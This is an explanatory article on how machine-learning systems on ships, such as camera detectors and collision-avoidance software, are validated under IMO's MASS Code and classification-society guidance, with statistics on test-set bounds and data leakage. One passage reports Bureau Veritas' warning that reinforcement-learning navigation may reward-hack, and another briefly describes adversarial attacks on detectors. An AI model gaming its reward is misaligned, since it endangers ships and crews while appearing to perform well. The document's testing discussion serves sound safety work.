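# Validating machine-learning systems on ships: test sets, adversarial testing, out-of-distribution performance and simulation

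## What learned systems run on ships, and what does validating one mean?

In machine learning, a computer fits a program to data, such as thousands of examples of tugs and buoys, instead of a person writing out rules for telling them apart. Bureau Veritas' *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* lists current maritime uses that include recognising nearby objects with cameras or other sensors, planning routes, monitoring gas consumption and, for navies, searching for mines with drones. Some of these programs only advise the crew, while others change the ship's heading. Where a wrong output could put a ship aground or into another vessel, someone has to validate the program before it is used, which means showing that it is safe enough for the job.

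The maker of such a program has to convince both the maritime authority of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, and a classification society. The maritime authority is responsible for the ship's safety certificates. Classification societies, such as Bureau Veritas in France and DNV in Norway, set technical rules for ships and survey them, often on the flag state's behalf. In 2023, for example, DNV granted a design verification report for HiNAS Control, a navigation system from the Korean company Avikus, and the Liberian ship registry then gave the system approval in principle. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. Under the code, either the flag state's authority or an organisation it recognises issues an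 autonomous ship's safety certificate.

### From examples to a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. In a camera system the input is an image and the output is a list of boxes, each with a label ("tanker", "buoy") and a confidence between 0 and 1. The training data are inputs with the right answers attached, for instance photographs on which people have drawn a box around every vessel. A training program runs the model on these photographs, measures how far its outputs lie from the right answers, shifts the parameters a little to narrow the gap, and repeats this many times over. In symbols, if f is the model, θ its parameters, xᵢ the i-th of N images, yᵢ the right answer for it and L a measure of error, training looks for the θ that makes the average error small:

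(1/N) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

A model with enough parameters can do well on this sum by fitting the peculiarities of the photographs it trained on. Developers therefore set aside some of the labelled data before training, called the test set, and score the finished model on it. Bureau Veritas' guidance note NI692, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), says the training set should share no items with the other datasets.

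A distribution is the range of conditions in a body of data and how often each occurs. For example, photographs from a Dutch harbour in summer show many barges, a lot of daylight and no ice. A test set drawn at random from those photographs has the same distribution, so a model's score on it estimates the model's average error on new photographs of the same kind, but not on photographs with ice. An input that differs significantly from the training data is out of distribution (OOD), and a test score may not apply to it.

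### Four kinds of shipboard system

Object detection from camera images is the clearest example of a learned system on ships. In an example analysis in its guidance note NI692, Bureau Veritas breaks a collision warning into steps: a camera records the surroundings, a processor prepares the image, and a learned detector marks possible targets on it. Commercial systems add other sensors. According to its product page, *Autonomous navigation and collision avoidance*, Avikus' HiNAS Control combines cameras with thermal cameras, radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), over which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. The worst error is a missed vessel. A small fibreglass boat may carry no AIS transmitter and return only a weak radar echo, so the camera has the best chance of detecting it. False detections also do harm. In one of NI692's invented incident reports, radar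 noise in heavy weather causes a false collision warning lasting thirty seconds, during which the crew have to switch off the autonomous navigation and take manual control.

A collision-avoidance system takes the detected positions, courses and speeds of nearby ships, along with its own ship's motion and planned route, and produces a new heading or speed. HiNAS Control sends both directly to the ship as commands for heading and engine revolutions. The manoeuvre has to follow COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, which specify, for example, which of two crossing ships gives way. The regulations date from 1972 and have been in force since 15 July 1977, but engineers are still publishing on how to implement them in software, as in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026). An error can turn a safe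 passing into a collision even when the manoeuvre isn't reckless, if the officer on the other ship expected a different one.

*Avikus maritime self-piloting internationally certified* (Payne, 2026) reported on 14 April that DNV had given HiNAS Control type approval, which approves the product itself for use on many ships. Avikus says its work with DNV took more than three years and covered alarms, the display of navigational information and control of the ship, with collision avoidance judged against COLREG. The company reports over 500 orders to date. Forty of the systems are to go to the Korean carrier HMM, under a contract described in Marine Link's *Landmark Contract Inked on Autonomous Nav* (2026). HiNAS Control remains an assistant, and Avikus requires a certified officer on the bridge whenever it is running.

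Some collision-avoidance software is trained by reinforcement learning. The program tries out manoeuvres, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes and a penalty for bad ones. Training adjusts its parameters to increase the reward it collects. The training distribution consists of the encounters the simulator produces rather than labelled photographs, and the reward is a formula meant to approximate good seamanship. Bureau Veritas warns of reward hacking, in which the program achieves a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which could result in unsafe navigation. Research projects include *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) and *Sim2Sea* (2026), which deals with transferring a navigation policy from a simulator to real vessels in congested waters. Avikus did not say in announcing the type approval that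 reinforcement learning chooses HiNAS Control's manoeuvres, so the approval is not evidence that a classification society has accepted such a method.

Some learned systems predict propulsion power or fuel use. They take inputs such as forecast wind and waves, currents, loading and speed, and output an estimate, such as the power needed to hold a given speed or the fuel a route will burn. Avikus says that HiNAS Control uses weather forecasts, currents, the vessel's dynamics and its loading to set engine revolutions, and gives the saving as 3 to 8 per cent in one place and up to 15 per cent in another. ABS (2025), an American classification society, issued a statement of compliance for the framework Avikus uses to predict such savings, after a project with HMM and the Liberian registry that drew on performance data from ships with the system installed. The statement covers the prediction method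 and does not guarantee any particular percentage. Most prediction errors cost money, but underestimating the power needed can also affect safety if it leaves a ship without reserve against a headwind close to shore.

Machinery monitoring systems take sensor readings from an engine or pump, such as temperatures and pressures, and output a warning or a probability of failure. Bureau Veritas uses predictive maintenance of marine engines as its first example of machine learning, and in another of its example tables an operator reviews the predicted probabilities before changing the maintenance schedule. When a person reviews the output, a false alarm mostly leads to an unnecessary inspection. A missed fault is worse because it may end in a loss of propulsion in a busy strait, with nothing on the display to show when the model went wrong. NI692 calls this "silent failure".

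### Why there is no specification to check the code against

An engineer can compare the code of ordinary ship software directly with its requirements. For example, an alarm might be required to sound when another ship is going to pass within half a nautical mile in less than ten minutes. The code contains a comparison for each of these two limits, and a tester can try values on either side of both.

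A camera detector also has a top-level requirement, such as reporting every vessel within two miles, but no series of more detailed requirements connects it to the code. Nobody has managed to define in pixel values what makes part of an image a fishing boat, which is why developers use machine learning. Bureau Veritas describes systems that find patterns "without being explicitly programmed with rules". Instead of rules, the developer has labelled photographs, a finite set of examples that are probably mislabelled in places and don't specify what to do in the cases between them. Training produces a long list of numbers. ResNet50, the image network named in the note's specimen documentation, has roughly 25 million of them. An inspector can confirm that the computer multiplies and adds these numbers correctly and still not know whether the detector will miss a grey hull against a grey sea.

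Collision avoidance is slightly better off because it at least has written rules, COLREG, but they were written for mariners. They require action in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship, and the officer on watch must judge what that means in each encounter.

### The conditions of use, and the conditions in the data

IMO's Code defines two ways to describe the conditions under which a system or ship is meant to work. The Operational Design Domain (ODD) is the range of conditions in which a single system or function can operate as intended, including internal events such as a component failure. The Operational Envelope (OE) describes what the whole ship can and cannot do, in which waters and weather, and with what division of work between people and machines. It must cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states.

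For a small container ship that trades in the southern Baltic, the camera detector's ODD might require visibility above two nautical miles, waves of at most 2.5 metres, no more than twelve ships within six nautical miles, and a location within the southern Baltic. (The visibility figure comes from Bureau Veritas' specimen ODD, and the traffic limit takes its form from an annex to the MASS Code; the other values are made up.) The ship's OE can be wider. It might allow visibility down to half a mile if the radar works, the ship slows down and an officer keeps watch on the bridge.

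If fog cuts visibility to one mile, the detector is outside its ODD, but the ship can continue under radar at reduced speed, so it is still within its OE. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the radar also fails, the ship can no longer stay within the OE and must enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance. For this ship, that might mean stopping, holding position and calling for help. Bureau Veritas uses the same terms slightly differently, applying the Operational Envelope to the states of the machine-learning system itself. IMO's usage applies on an autonomous ship's certificate, because the record attached to it has a section for the ship's OE.

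An ODD is different from a training distribution, although both seem to describe the conditions a system is for. People choose the ODD's short list of limits on the basis of a risk assessment, and a given moment at sea falls either inside those limits or outside them. A training distribution describes the data the system learned from. It has frequencies as well as limits, and it covers everything that varies in the images, whether or not anyone thought to list it, such as the height of the camera, salt on the lens, low sun on the water and the paint schemes of the local ferries. An instrument can measure visibility for comparison with the ODD's limit, but no instrument directly measures whether the present image resembles the training images.

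A system's permitted operating conditions can extend beyond those its data cover well without anyone noticing. In Bureau Veritas's specimen documents, the environmental limits allow operation by day and by night, but most of the data in the image dataset come from daylight hours. The specimens also include a maintenance report in which the developer retrains the detector on more data because operators had found that it detected small vessels poorly at night and in moderate fog. Elsewhere, Bureau Veritas gives the example of a vision system trained only on images from ideal weather, which may perform poorly in fog, storms or darkness.

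To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose that 98 per cent of the images in both the training and test data are from daytime, and that the detector misses 1 vessel in 100 by day and 30 in 100 by night. Its miss rate on the test set is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 30, or about 1.6 per cent. The rate rises to 15.5 per cent on a ship that meets half its traffic in the dark. The model is the same and the ODD permits both day and night traffic, so the increase comes from the larger share of night encounters.

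### Two meanings of validation

Paragraph 4.42 of IMO's Code defines validation as testing and evaluation to prove that an autonomous ship and its systems are "effective, dependable and safe during real world operations". The proof must cover normal, abnormal and adverse conditions. The next paragraph defines verification as testing against the technical requirements at a particular stage of development. With a learned model, verification can cover the outer requirements and the ordinary code around the model, but there is no specification to test the rest against. Validation therefore has to establish much more for a learned model than for the alarm described above.

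People who build models use "validation" more narrowly, to mean a step during development. They train several candidate models, or one model with several settings, compare the results on a portion of the data called the validation set, and keep the best. Because they used that data to choose the model, its score there tends to overstate how well it will perform on new data. A model can pass this kind of validation without being tested on a ship.

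Bureau Veritas uses "validation" in both senses in NI692. In the first section, it means comparing configurations to select the best model. In the second, it is the job of the deployer, the party that puts the system into service, who must show with data from actual operation that the system performs as expected. In the specimen tables, an evaluation report lists an accuracy of 0.918 for "validation" and 0.905 for testing. A couple of pages later, a "validation report" records how quickly operators overrode the system (0.78 seconds on average). Because the same word is used for both, a surveyor could take the 0.918 as evidence of safety at sea, which would be a serious mistake.

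### Four kinds of evidence

Validation in IMO's sense requires several kinds of testing, because no single test covers all the conditions in the definition. Four kinds matter most for learned systems.

| Kind of evidence | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test score | Runs the model on labelled data kept back from training | How often does the model err on new data of the kind it trained on? |
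| Adversarial test | Alters inputs on purpose to cause an error | How small a deliberate change is enough to make the model fail? |
| OOD performance characterisation | Measures errors and stated confidence as conditions move away from the training distribution | How quickly does performance fall off, and does confidence fall with it? |
| Operational simulation | Runs the system in a virtual sea with modelled ship, sensors, weather and traffic | Does the ship stay safe through a whole encounter? |

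Bureau Veritas's specimen evaluation report has a line each for test sets, adversarial testing and out-of-distribution (OOD) characterisation, and the note lists simulation among the methods that a deployer may use. OOD characterisation, which a tester does ashore, is different from OOD detection, in which a system on board tries to recognise, while it runs, that its current input is unlike its training data. Detection is another function of the ship's software and needs validating like the rest.

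Test sets, adversarial testing and out-of-distribution testing usually score a model one output at a time, but harm at sea seldom depends on a single output. A detector that loses a ferry in one video frame and finds it again in the next does no harm, but losing it for twenty seconds while the avoidance system is choosing which way to turn may sink a vessel. Of the four methods, only simulation shows this difference, and its results are only as reliable as its model of the sea.

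## What do the current maritime rules ask a developer to show?

The main documents for a developer are IMO's MASS Code, which sets out how a flag state approves an autonomous ship, and classification societies' guidance on assessing the systems aboard. The Code is voluntary, and Bureau Veritas' NI692, which deals specifically with machine learning, is a guidance note. A flag state or classification society can still ask for the evidence either document describes before approving a ship.

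### Which ships the MASS Code covers

IMO adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111) and invited governments to put it into effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, if they have systems for autonomous or remote operation and their flag state considers compliance with the other rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

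Automation brings a ship under the Code only if it adds to or replaces something the crew would otherwise do in controlling the ship. A single function can qualify even if people on board handle all the others, so a learned detector that feeds an autonomous steering system could come under the Code on a fully crewed ship. A program that only estimates fuel use for the owner's office probably would not.

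The standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. IMO's chapter on approval gives no accident rate for that level. Instead, the company seeking approval, called the submitter, agrees with the flag state on evaluation criteria and a plan for assessing them. If a camera detector takes over part of a lookout's work, the submitter has to work out for each ship how many missed vessels would make the detector worse than the lookout.

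### Five steps to a certificate

The approval process has five steps: preliminary design development, preliminary design approval, testing, final approval and operation. The steps may overlap, and the flag state may accept a different process. The small Baltic container ship from the previous section can serve as an example, with invented details.

In the first step, the submitter writes a Concept of Operations (ConOps), which describes the ship, its autonomous functions and the conditions it will work in. A first risk assessment identifies the functions that matter most for safety. For the container ship, these would include detecting small boats without AIS. The submitter also drafts the approval basis, which contains the requirements that later tests must show the ship meets.

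The second step requires a full risk assessment of every function affected by autonomous or remote operation. The submitter lists which tasks are done by people and which by machines, in normal operation and in emergencies, and documents any departures from existing regulations. By the end of this step, the design should be clear enough to set testable performance criteria.

The submitter then writes a verification and validation plan, which the flag state has to approve. According to annex 1 of the Code, the plan should consider:

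- high-risk functions and components identified in the risk assessment
- boundary conditions, safety requirements and constraints
- cybersecurity features that protect safety-critical components
- incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing
- reactions to faults and failures
- fail-safe modes and fallback states
- procedures for the tests themselves
- ways to keep the tests from adding new hazards.

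For the container ship's detector, an unexpected input might be an image taken through a salt-covered lens, and a timing error might be a video frame that arrives two seconds late. Adversarial and OOD tests would both fit under "incorrect and unexpected inputs", but IMO names neither in the annex. A submitter could meet that line of the plan with tests that use blank images and missing frames, which are easy to produce, but these tests would show little about whether the detector works in fog.

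Testing is the third step. The submitter sends the flag state each test procedure before the test and a report linking the results to the plan afterwards. IMO recommends model tests or simulations of the control system before tests on the full-size ship, but simulation-based testing "should not replace full-scale testing".

Setting performance criteria before the tests makes it harder to choose a pass mark that suits the scores. However, the submitter may update the approval basis and the plan in response to test results. This is sensible when a test reveals an unforeseen hazard, but it could also let the submitter lower a threshold that the detector failed to meet. The flag state therefore needs to check what each revision changes.

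A ship needs a certificate to start operating, but it has to operate to complete its full-scale test. The flag state can therefore issue a provisional certificate before the test. By then, the submitter must have tested and verified the individual systems, the reviewers must have accepted the results of any simulation in the plan, and the design documents must be up to date and approved. The certificate is valid only for a stated period and test area. IMO also calls for extra protection during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For a ship intended to sail without a crew, this could mean keeping a crew aboard.

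According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, it was still unclear shortly before adoption whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. Under the adopted text, the flag state issues them, although the tests may take place in the coastal state's waters.

Provisional certificates give simulation more weight, because accepted simulation results can help put a ship among other traffic before it has passed its full-scale test. An error in the simulator could then endanger other people. This is one reason ABS has published guidance on validating simulators.

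For final approval, the submitter completes the tests, links each result to its item in the plan and summarises why the ship is equivalent to a conventional one. An initial survey follows. In the fifth step, the submitter proposes what surveyors should inspect in later years, and the flag state can attach conditions to the ship's operation.

### What the Code asks of software

Section 9.12 calls for "comprehensive testing and validation" of the ship's systems through detailed simulation and tests of components, their integration and the complete system. Remote operators, who control or supervise a ship from another location, should take part in validation in real-case scenarios before the ship or its control centre receives its certificates.

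Under the software principles in Chapter 10, each program needs an explicit ODD, and developers or operators should test the program's effectiveness and robustness throughout its life. They should also be able to audit its methods and data sources. The crew or remote operators must be able to check its outputs and override it. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO also says that a system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD.

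Chapter 10 of the Code treats learned models and ordinary programs alike, even though IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) presents the Code as a way to integrate "AI-enabled" ships into world shipping. The chapter has no separate requirements for training sets, test sets or confidence scores.

IMO wants software to be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, but it is difficult to tell how strictly to interpret this. On a strict reading, an image network might never qualify, because nobody can fully explain how its parameters produce a label. The same paragraph gives a more modest purpose, which is that the relevant people should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed. A developer could meet this with good records of the data, the tests and the known weaknesses. The flag state has to decide which reading applies.

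IMO also asks for a new survey after major modifications to autonomous systems, such as updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. Retraining doesn't clearly fit this example. It can change every parameter in a detector without changing the surrounding code, and the new version may run just as stably while missing more small boats. Retraining could still count as a major modification, but a flag state would have to treat a loss of accuracy as a safety matter even when the software runs without faults.

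Besides any survey, the owner should re-evaluate the ConOps after any software change to the ship and, if the ConOps changes, repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The ship must also keep logs for at least 30 days in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions. These logs could show how a retrained detector performs at sea, if someone saves the relevant parts before the storage period ends.

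### The timetable for binding rules

IMO plans to develop a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, governments and industry are supposed to try out the voluntary version in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. Shipping Australia's *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)* describes the phase's expected work as collecting and analysing data and revising the Code.

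The Maritime Safety Committee agreed in May 2026 to hold this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. The Committee postponed the matter to its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of early October it has not decided on a framework. Under the draft instructions for that session, the working group would develop the framework, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository and requests to the other IMO bodies that will review the Code.

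Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea a three-stage process modelled on IMO's experience with ballast water rules. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, wants standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Several delegations consider the timetable unrealistic and would move entry into force to 2036. IMO reports that the working group called entry into force in 2032 ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, with the option of revisiting that target.

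The reporting template could greatly affect how IMO eventually treats learned models. If it collects test conditions and scores along with what later happened at sea, the people drafting the mandatory code could see which tests predict trouble. With only accident reports and general comments, they would have little basis for setting a minimum detection rate or deciding how severe an adversarial test should be.

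### Two reports under Bureau Veritas' guidance

Bureau Veritas goes into much more detail about the model itself. NI692 lists 18 items of documentation, from the operational context and risk assessment to data collection, monitoring and maintenance. It excludes language models and leaves cybersecurity to a separate set of rules. It also excludes the integration of learned systems into larger systems, which matters for a camera detector because it is usually part of a larger collision-avoidance system. However, NI692 does call for a test of compatibility with the broader system.

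The provider develops the model and the deployer adapts and operates the system, though one company may do both. The provider evaluates the model on performance, robustness, reproducibility, confidence, security, complexity, explainability and interpretability. For each, the provider chooses at least one measure, explains why it suits the task, justifies an acceptable score and reports the result. The provider then gives the completed evaluation report to the deployer.

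Bureau Veritas's NI692 includes an example of such a report for an image-based detector. The thresholds and scores in the example are illustrative, and other developers do not have to meet them.

| Measure | Acceptable score | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 0.90 | Training 0.92; test 0.905; validation 0.918 |
| Overlap between predicted and correct boxes | Mean of at least 0.75 | Mean 0.77; minimum 0.69; maximum 0.84 |
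| Accuracy under a Fast Gradient Sign Method attack | At least 0.85 | Mean 0.88; minimum 0.83; maximum 0.89 |
| OOD accuracy | At least 0.80 | Mean 0.82; minimum 0.76; maximum 0.84 |

The Fast Gradient Sign Method slightly changes the pixels of an image in the directions that increase the model's error. In the example, the mean accuracy under this attack meets the threshold of 0.85, but the minimum is 0.83. The mean out-of-distribution score also meets its threshold of 0.80, but the minimum is 0.76. The table specifies that the threshold for overlap between boxes applies to the mean. It doesn't specify this for the attack or the out-of-distribution test, yet the accompanying comments treat both results as satisfactory.

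The importance of the low minima depends on what the provider averaged, which the example omits. Suppose the OOD test used equal numbers of images from rain, low sun, moderate fog and night. Accuracies of 0.84 in the first three conditions and 0.76 at night would produce exactly the reported mean, minimum and maximum. The model would make 24 errors per 100 predictions at night, which is a serious problem for a ship that sails every night. A minimum from one small, unusually difficult batch of images would be less worrying. A surveyor should ask for the separate results before accepting the mean.

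The table also does not state how much the attack changed each pixel, so the mean score of 0.88 under attack could come from a robust model or from a very weak attack. An attack that changed nothing would leave accuracy at 0.905, assuming the provider used the same test set.

The deployer then validates the system with data from actual operation. A system that has not yet entered service has no such data, so in practice the deployer would need sea trials or a period in which the model runs alongside the crew without controlling anything. Bureau Veritas lists seven validation procedures:

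- repeating the reliability evaluation
- testing whether operators can stop or override the system
- trials under expected operating conditions
- tests in normal, degraded, fallback and contingency states
- tests under expected and unexpected ODD conditions
- tests of compatibility with the broader system
- checks of operator training and documentation.

The deployer may use statistical analysis, formal mathematical proof, empirical tests, simulation or an assessment of qualities such as usability. The validation report describes each method and gives the acceptable and actual results. In the example report, the slowest operator override takes 0.95 seconds against a limit of one second, and the slowest recovery from a change of state takes 1.9 seconds against a limit of two. These results are useful but mainly concern control of the system. A detector could pass both tests and still miss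 a fishing boat, so the deployer also needs the other procedures.

### Checks after the system enters service

The deployer also sets limits for the system's scores while it runs and defines an automatic response if a score exceeds them, such as alerting the crew or suspending autonomous actions. These limits should be as strict as possible, and the classification society may reject them. For example, Bureau Veritas notes that a maximum error rate of 0.3 may not be good enough.

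The maximum error rate in its specimen operating log is 0.08. The minimum accuracy in the evaluation report described above is 0.90, which allows an error rate of 0.10, and the model's error rate on the test set is 0.095. The two documents may measure errors differently, but if they use the same measure, this model would be expected to exceed its operating limit fairly often even in familiar conditions. A real applicant should make sure that its test threshold and its operating limit agree.

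Errors are also hard to measure during a voyage, because finding out that the detector missed a boat requires comparing its output with another source, such as radar, AIS or an officer's report. The specimen log gives an error rate without naming the source used for comparison. If the deployer calculates the rate only from vessels that carry AIS, it leaves out many of the small boats for which the camera matters most.

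After an update, Bureau Veritas expects new evaluation and validation reports and a reassessment of the risks. The system needs a new approval if the change affects its operational context, which consists of the ConOps, the Operational Envelope and the ODD. Extending the ODD to polar waters would therefore require a new approval, but retraining a detector to detect small vessels better at night normally would not if the ODD already included night. This is clearer than IMO's wording on software updates, because the provider has to test a retrained model again whether or not it needs a new approval.

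### DNV and the other societies

DNV covers AI in its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 and in a position paper from March 2026. In its announcement of the paper, DNV (2026) argues that one-time assurance is not enough because models, data and operating conditions change. It proposes first describing the whole system, including its users and operating environment, and then breaking the risks into manageable parts. The developer would support each claim, such as that the system is safe, with evidence and stated assumptions, and update the evidence as the system changes.

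DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* also recommends combining assurance with MLOps, the routine work of deploying, monitoring and updating learned models. Like Bureau Veritas, DNV wants monitoring to continue after approval. The main difference is that Bureau Veritas' NI692 has the developer work through a list of documents and tests, whereas DNV has the developer begin with a safety claim and find evidence for it. A list is easier for a surveyor to check, but a developer can complete it without showing that the results, taken together, mean the ship is safe. A structured argument addresses that problem more directly, although its quality depends on whether somebody challenges the assumptions.

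DNV wrote its paper for several industries, so a ship developer has to turn its principles into maritime tests. The paper's outline has no pass marks for detectors.

The other large classification societies have mostly approached the subject through autonomous ships and functions. ABS has requirements for autonomous and remote-control functions, and Lloyd's Register published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. ClassNK in Japan published guidelines on automated and autonomous operation in 2020, and the Korean Register has guidance for autonomous ships. These documents are based on what the ship or function has to do, whichever technology performs it. They help with the links between a detector, the steering and the crew, which NI692 largely leaves out. A developer may therefore need NI692 for the model and one of these documents for the rest of the ship.

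### European law and naval ships

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. Bureau Veritas asks for this classification in the ConOps, and its example classifies an autonomous navigation system as high-risk. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply most of its high-risk duties directly to products under the Marine Equipment Directive, 2014/90/EU, which already regulates much of the equipment on EU ships.

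Instead, the Act amends the directive so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as data quality, accuracy and robustness, into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards for marine equipment with AI safety components. The maker of such equipment must therefore follow the directive's testing standards, and the Act affects those tests only to the extent that the Commission adds its requirements to them. A product outside the directive needs a separate legal assessment.

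The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the MASS Code excludes warships, so navies mostly follow their defence ministries' rules. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems, including those on ships. It calls for rigorous verification and validation, and for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. After a software change, testers have to repeat earlier tests to check that safety features still work.

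For a naval developer, the expected operating conditions therefore include deliberate deception. A merchant ship may never meet anyone who tries to fool its camera, although interference with its other sensors is a realistic concern. The directive applies to weapons, so it does not cover validation of a learned collision-avoidance system on the same warship.

### What the documents leave undefined

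There are good reasons to avoid universal pass marks. IMO wants the Code to be technology-neutral and to avoid unintended barriers to new systems. A detector for a slow barge on a sheltered route also faces different hazards from one on a fast container ship. Without them, though, two developers can report the same score after tests of very different difficulty, and two flag states can reasonably disagree about whether the evidence is enough.

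For example, Bureau Veritas gives no way to measure how far data must differ from the training set to count as OOD. One provider might test on images taken in light rain, and another on images of unlit boats in fog at night. Both could report an accuracy of 0.82 and pass the example threshold, even though the second result would be much more impressive. Because the provider chooses the data and proposes the threshold, it has an incentive to choose mild conditions unless the deployer or the classification society insists on harder ones.

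NI692 gives providers even more freedom in testing robustness. It mentions adversarial testing only as an example, alongside perturbation testing, so a provider could argue that random noise is enough. If the provider does use an attack, the guidance does not specify the method, the size of the change, or whether the attacker may alter only the digital image or also objects at sea, for instance by painting a pattern on a hull.

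The rules also let each project decide how much simulation to use. In NI692, simulation is one of several methods the deployer may choose. IMO includes detailed simulation in section 9.12, but neither that section nor annex 1 specifies how many encounters to run, how to select them or how many failures are acceptable. Ten thousand encounters between two ships in open water could be weaker evidence than five hundred in a crowded strait at night. Under the Code, the submitter must propose the mix in the verification and validation plan, and the flag state must judge whether it is adequate.

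## What does a score on a held-out test set prove?

Bureau Veritas' example report gives a detector's test accuracy as 0.905 against a minimum of 0.90, but doesn't give the number of test images. Without that number, a surveyor can't tell whether the model meets the minimum or the provider happened to draw a slightly easy set of images. Statistical methods can distinguish the two cases if the test data meet certain conditions, but images collected at sea often don't meet them.

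### The guarantee and its margin

Suppose a developer finishes a model and then tests it on n images, each drawn independently from the same distribution as the images the model will process in service. Independence means that a mistake on one image doesn't make a mistake on the next any more likely.

Call the model's true error rate in service e, and the share of test images it gets wrong ê. If the developer repeated the test many times with new images, ê would average out at e, with a typical distance from it (the standard error) of

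√(e(1 − e)/n)

For large n, this gives an approximate upper bound on the true error rate:

ê + 1.645 · √(ê(1 − ê)/n)

The factor 1.645 makes it a one-sided 95 per cent bound, so the true error rate lies below the bound in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the lower bound on the example detector's accuracy is 0.905 − 1.645 · √(0.905 × 0.095/n). For this bound to reach 0.90, the subtracted term can be at most 0.005, which requires n = (1.645/0.005)² × 0.905 × 0.095, or about 9,300 images. With 1,000 images, the bound is only 0.890. Bureau Veritas' specimen metadata list an image dataset of 50,000 items. If the provider had kept a tenth of them for testing, the bound would be 0.898, just below 0.90. A model that scored 0.93 would need only about 200 images to reach 0.90, so a developer with little test data needs a score well above the threshold.

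The bound also holds only if nobody used the test results to choose the model. Suppose twenty models each have a true accuracy of 0.90 and make independent errors on the same 1,000 images. The highest score will average about 0.918 by chance. Real models tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

Competitions can limit this effect by keeping the test labels secret and restricting the number of entries. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes challenges that ran from 29 December to 15 March. In the thermal-camera challenge, each team could enter three times a day, for a total of more than 200 entries. The winners also ran their models on the 381 unlabelled test images and used the resulting boxes as extra training data. Their score therefore comes from images the models had already trained on, and it might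 be lower on new ones.

### Showing that failures are rare

The acceptable failure rate for a whole encounter is far lower than for a single image. Suppose a flag state wants evidence of fewer than one failure in 10,000 encounters. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

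(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 encounters without a single failure. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 47,000.

A ship that meets twenty others a day would need more than four years to collect 30,000 encounters. If the developer retrains the model during that time, the count starts again, because the earlier encounters tested different parameters. A hundred such ships would need about two weeks, but the results would cover only one season's weather.

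The failure rate for encounters can't be calculated from the image score alone, because it also depends on whether misses in different frames are related. Suppose a detector misses a ferry in 9.5 per cent of frames, and the collision-avoidance system needs only one detection in ten frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the ferry in all ten frames is less than one in ten billion. If they all come from the same patch of sun glare, the chance could be as high as 9.5 per cent.

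### Video frames from the same clip

Test images for ships usually come from video, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. A detector that misses a grey hull in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the second frame adds little information. For clips of m frames each, the standard formula for the effective number of independent frames is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the detector's errors on two frames from the same clip. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always gets either every frame in a clip right or every frame wrong.

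With 30 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5. A test set of 9,300 frames then carries about as much information as 600 independent frames, and the lower bound on the example detector's accuracy drops to 0.885. Longer clips hardly help, because at this correlation a clip never carries more information than two independent frames. The developer would need about 4,800 clips of 30 frames to support the claim of 0.90.

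The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value depends on the model and the footage. A developer can avoid guessing it by drawing whole clips at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the scores shows the margin of error.

The number of clips varies greatly among maritime datasets. *SeaClips* contains 31,000 frames, but they come from 74 videos with an average length of 14 seconds. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 150 independent frames. By contrast, *SeaShips* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2018) took 31,455 images from about 10,080 video segments. With roughly three images per segment, the same formula gives about 15,000 independent images.

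Even separate clips may not be independent. The 94 sequences in the MODS benchmark (Bovcon, Muhovič and colleagues, 2021) come from only eight voyages of a small uncrewed boat off Slovenia. Sequences from the same voyage probably share the weather, the light and some of the boats, so the number of independent samples may be closer to eight than to 94.

### Leakage from training data into the test

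Similar frames cause a more serious problem, called data leakage, if some go into the training set and others into the test set. The model can then score well by recognising a particular ferry or stretch of quay from the training set. NI692's rule that the training set should share no items with other datasets is meant to prevent this, but two frames taken a second apart are different items, so a provider can follow the rule and still have leakage.

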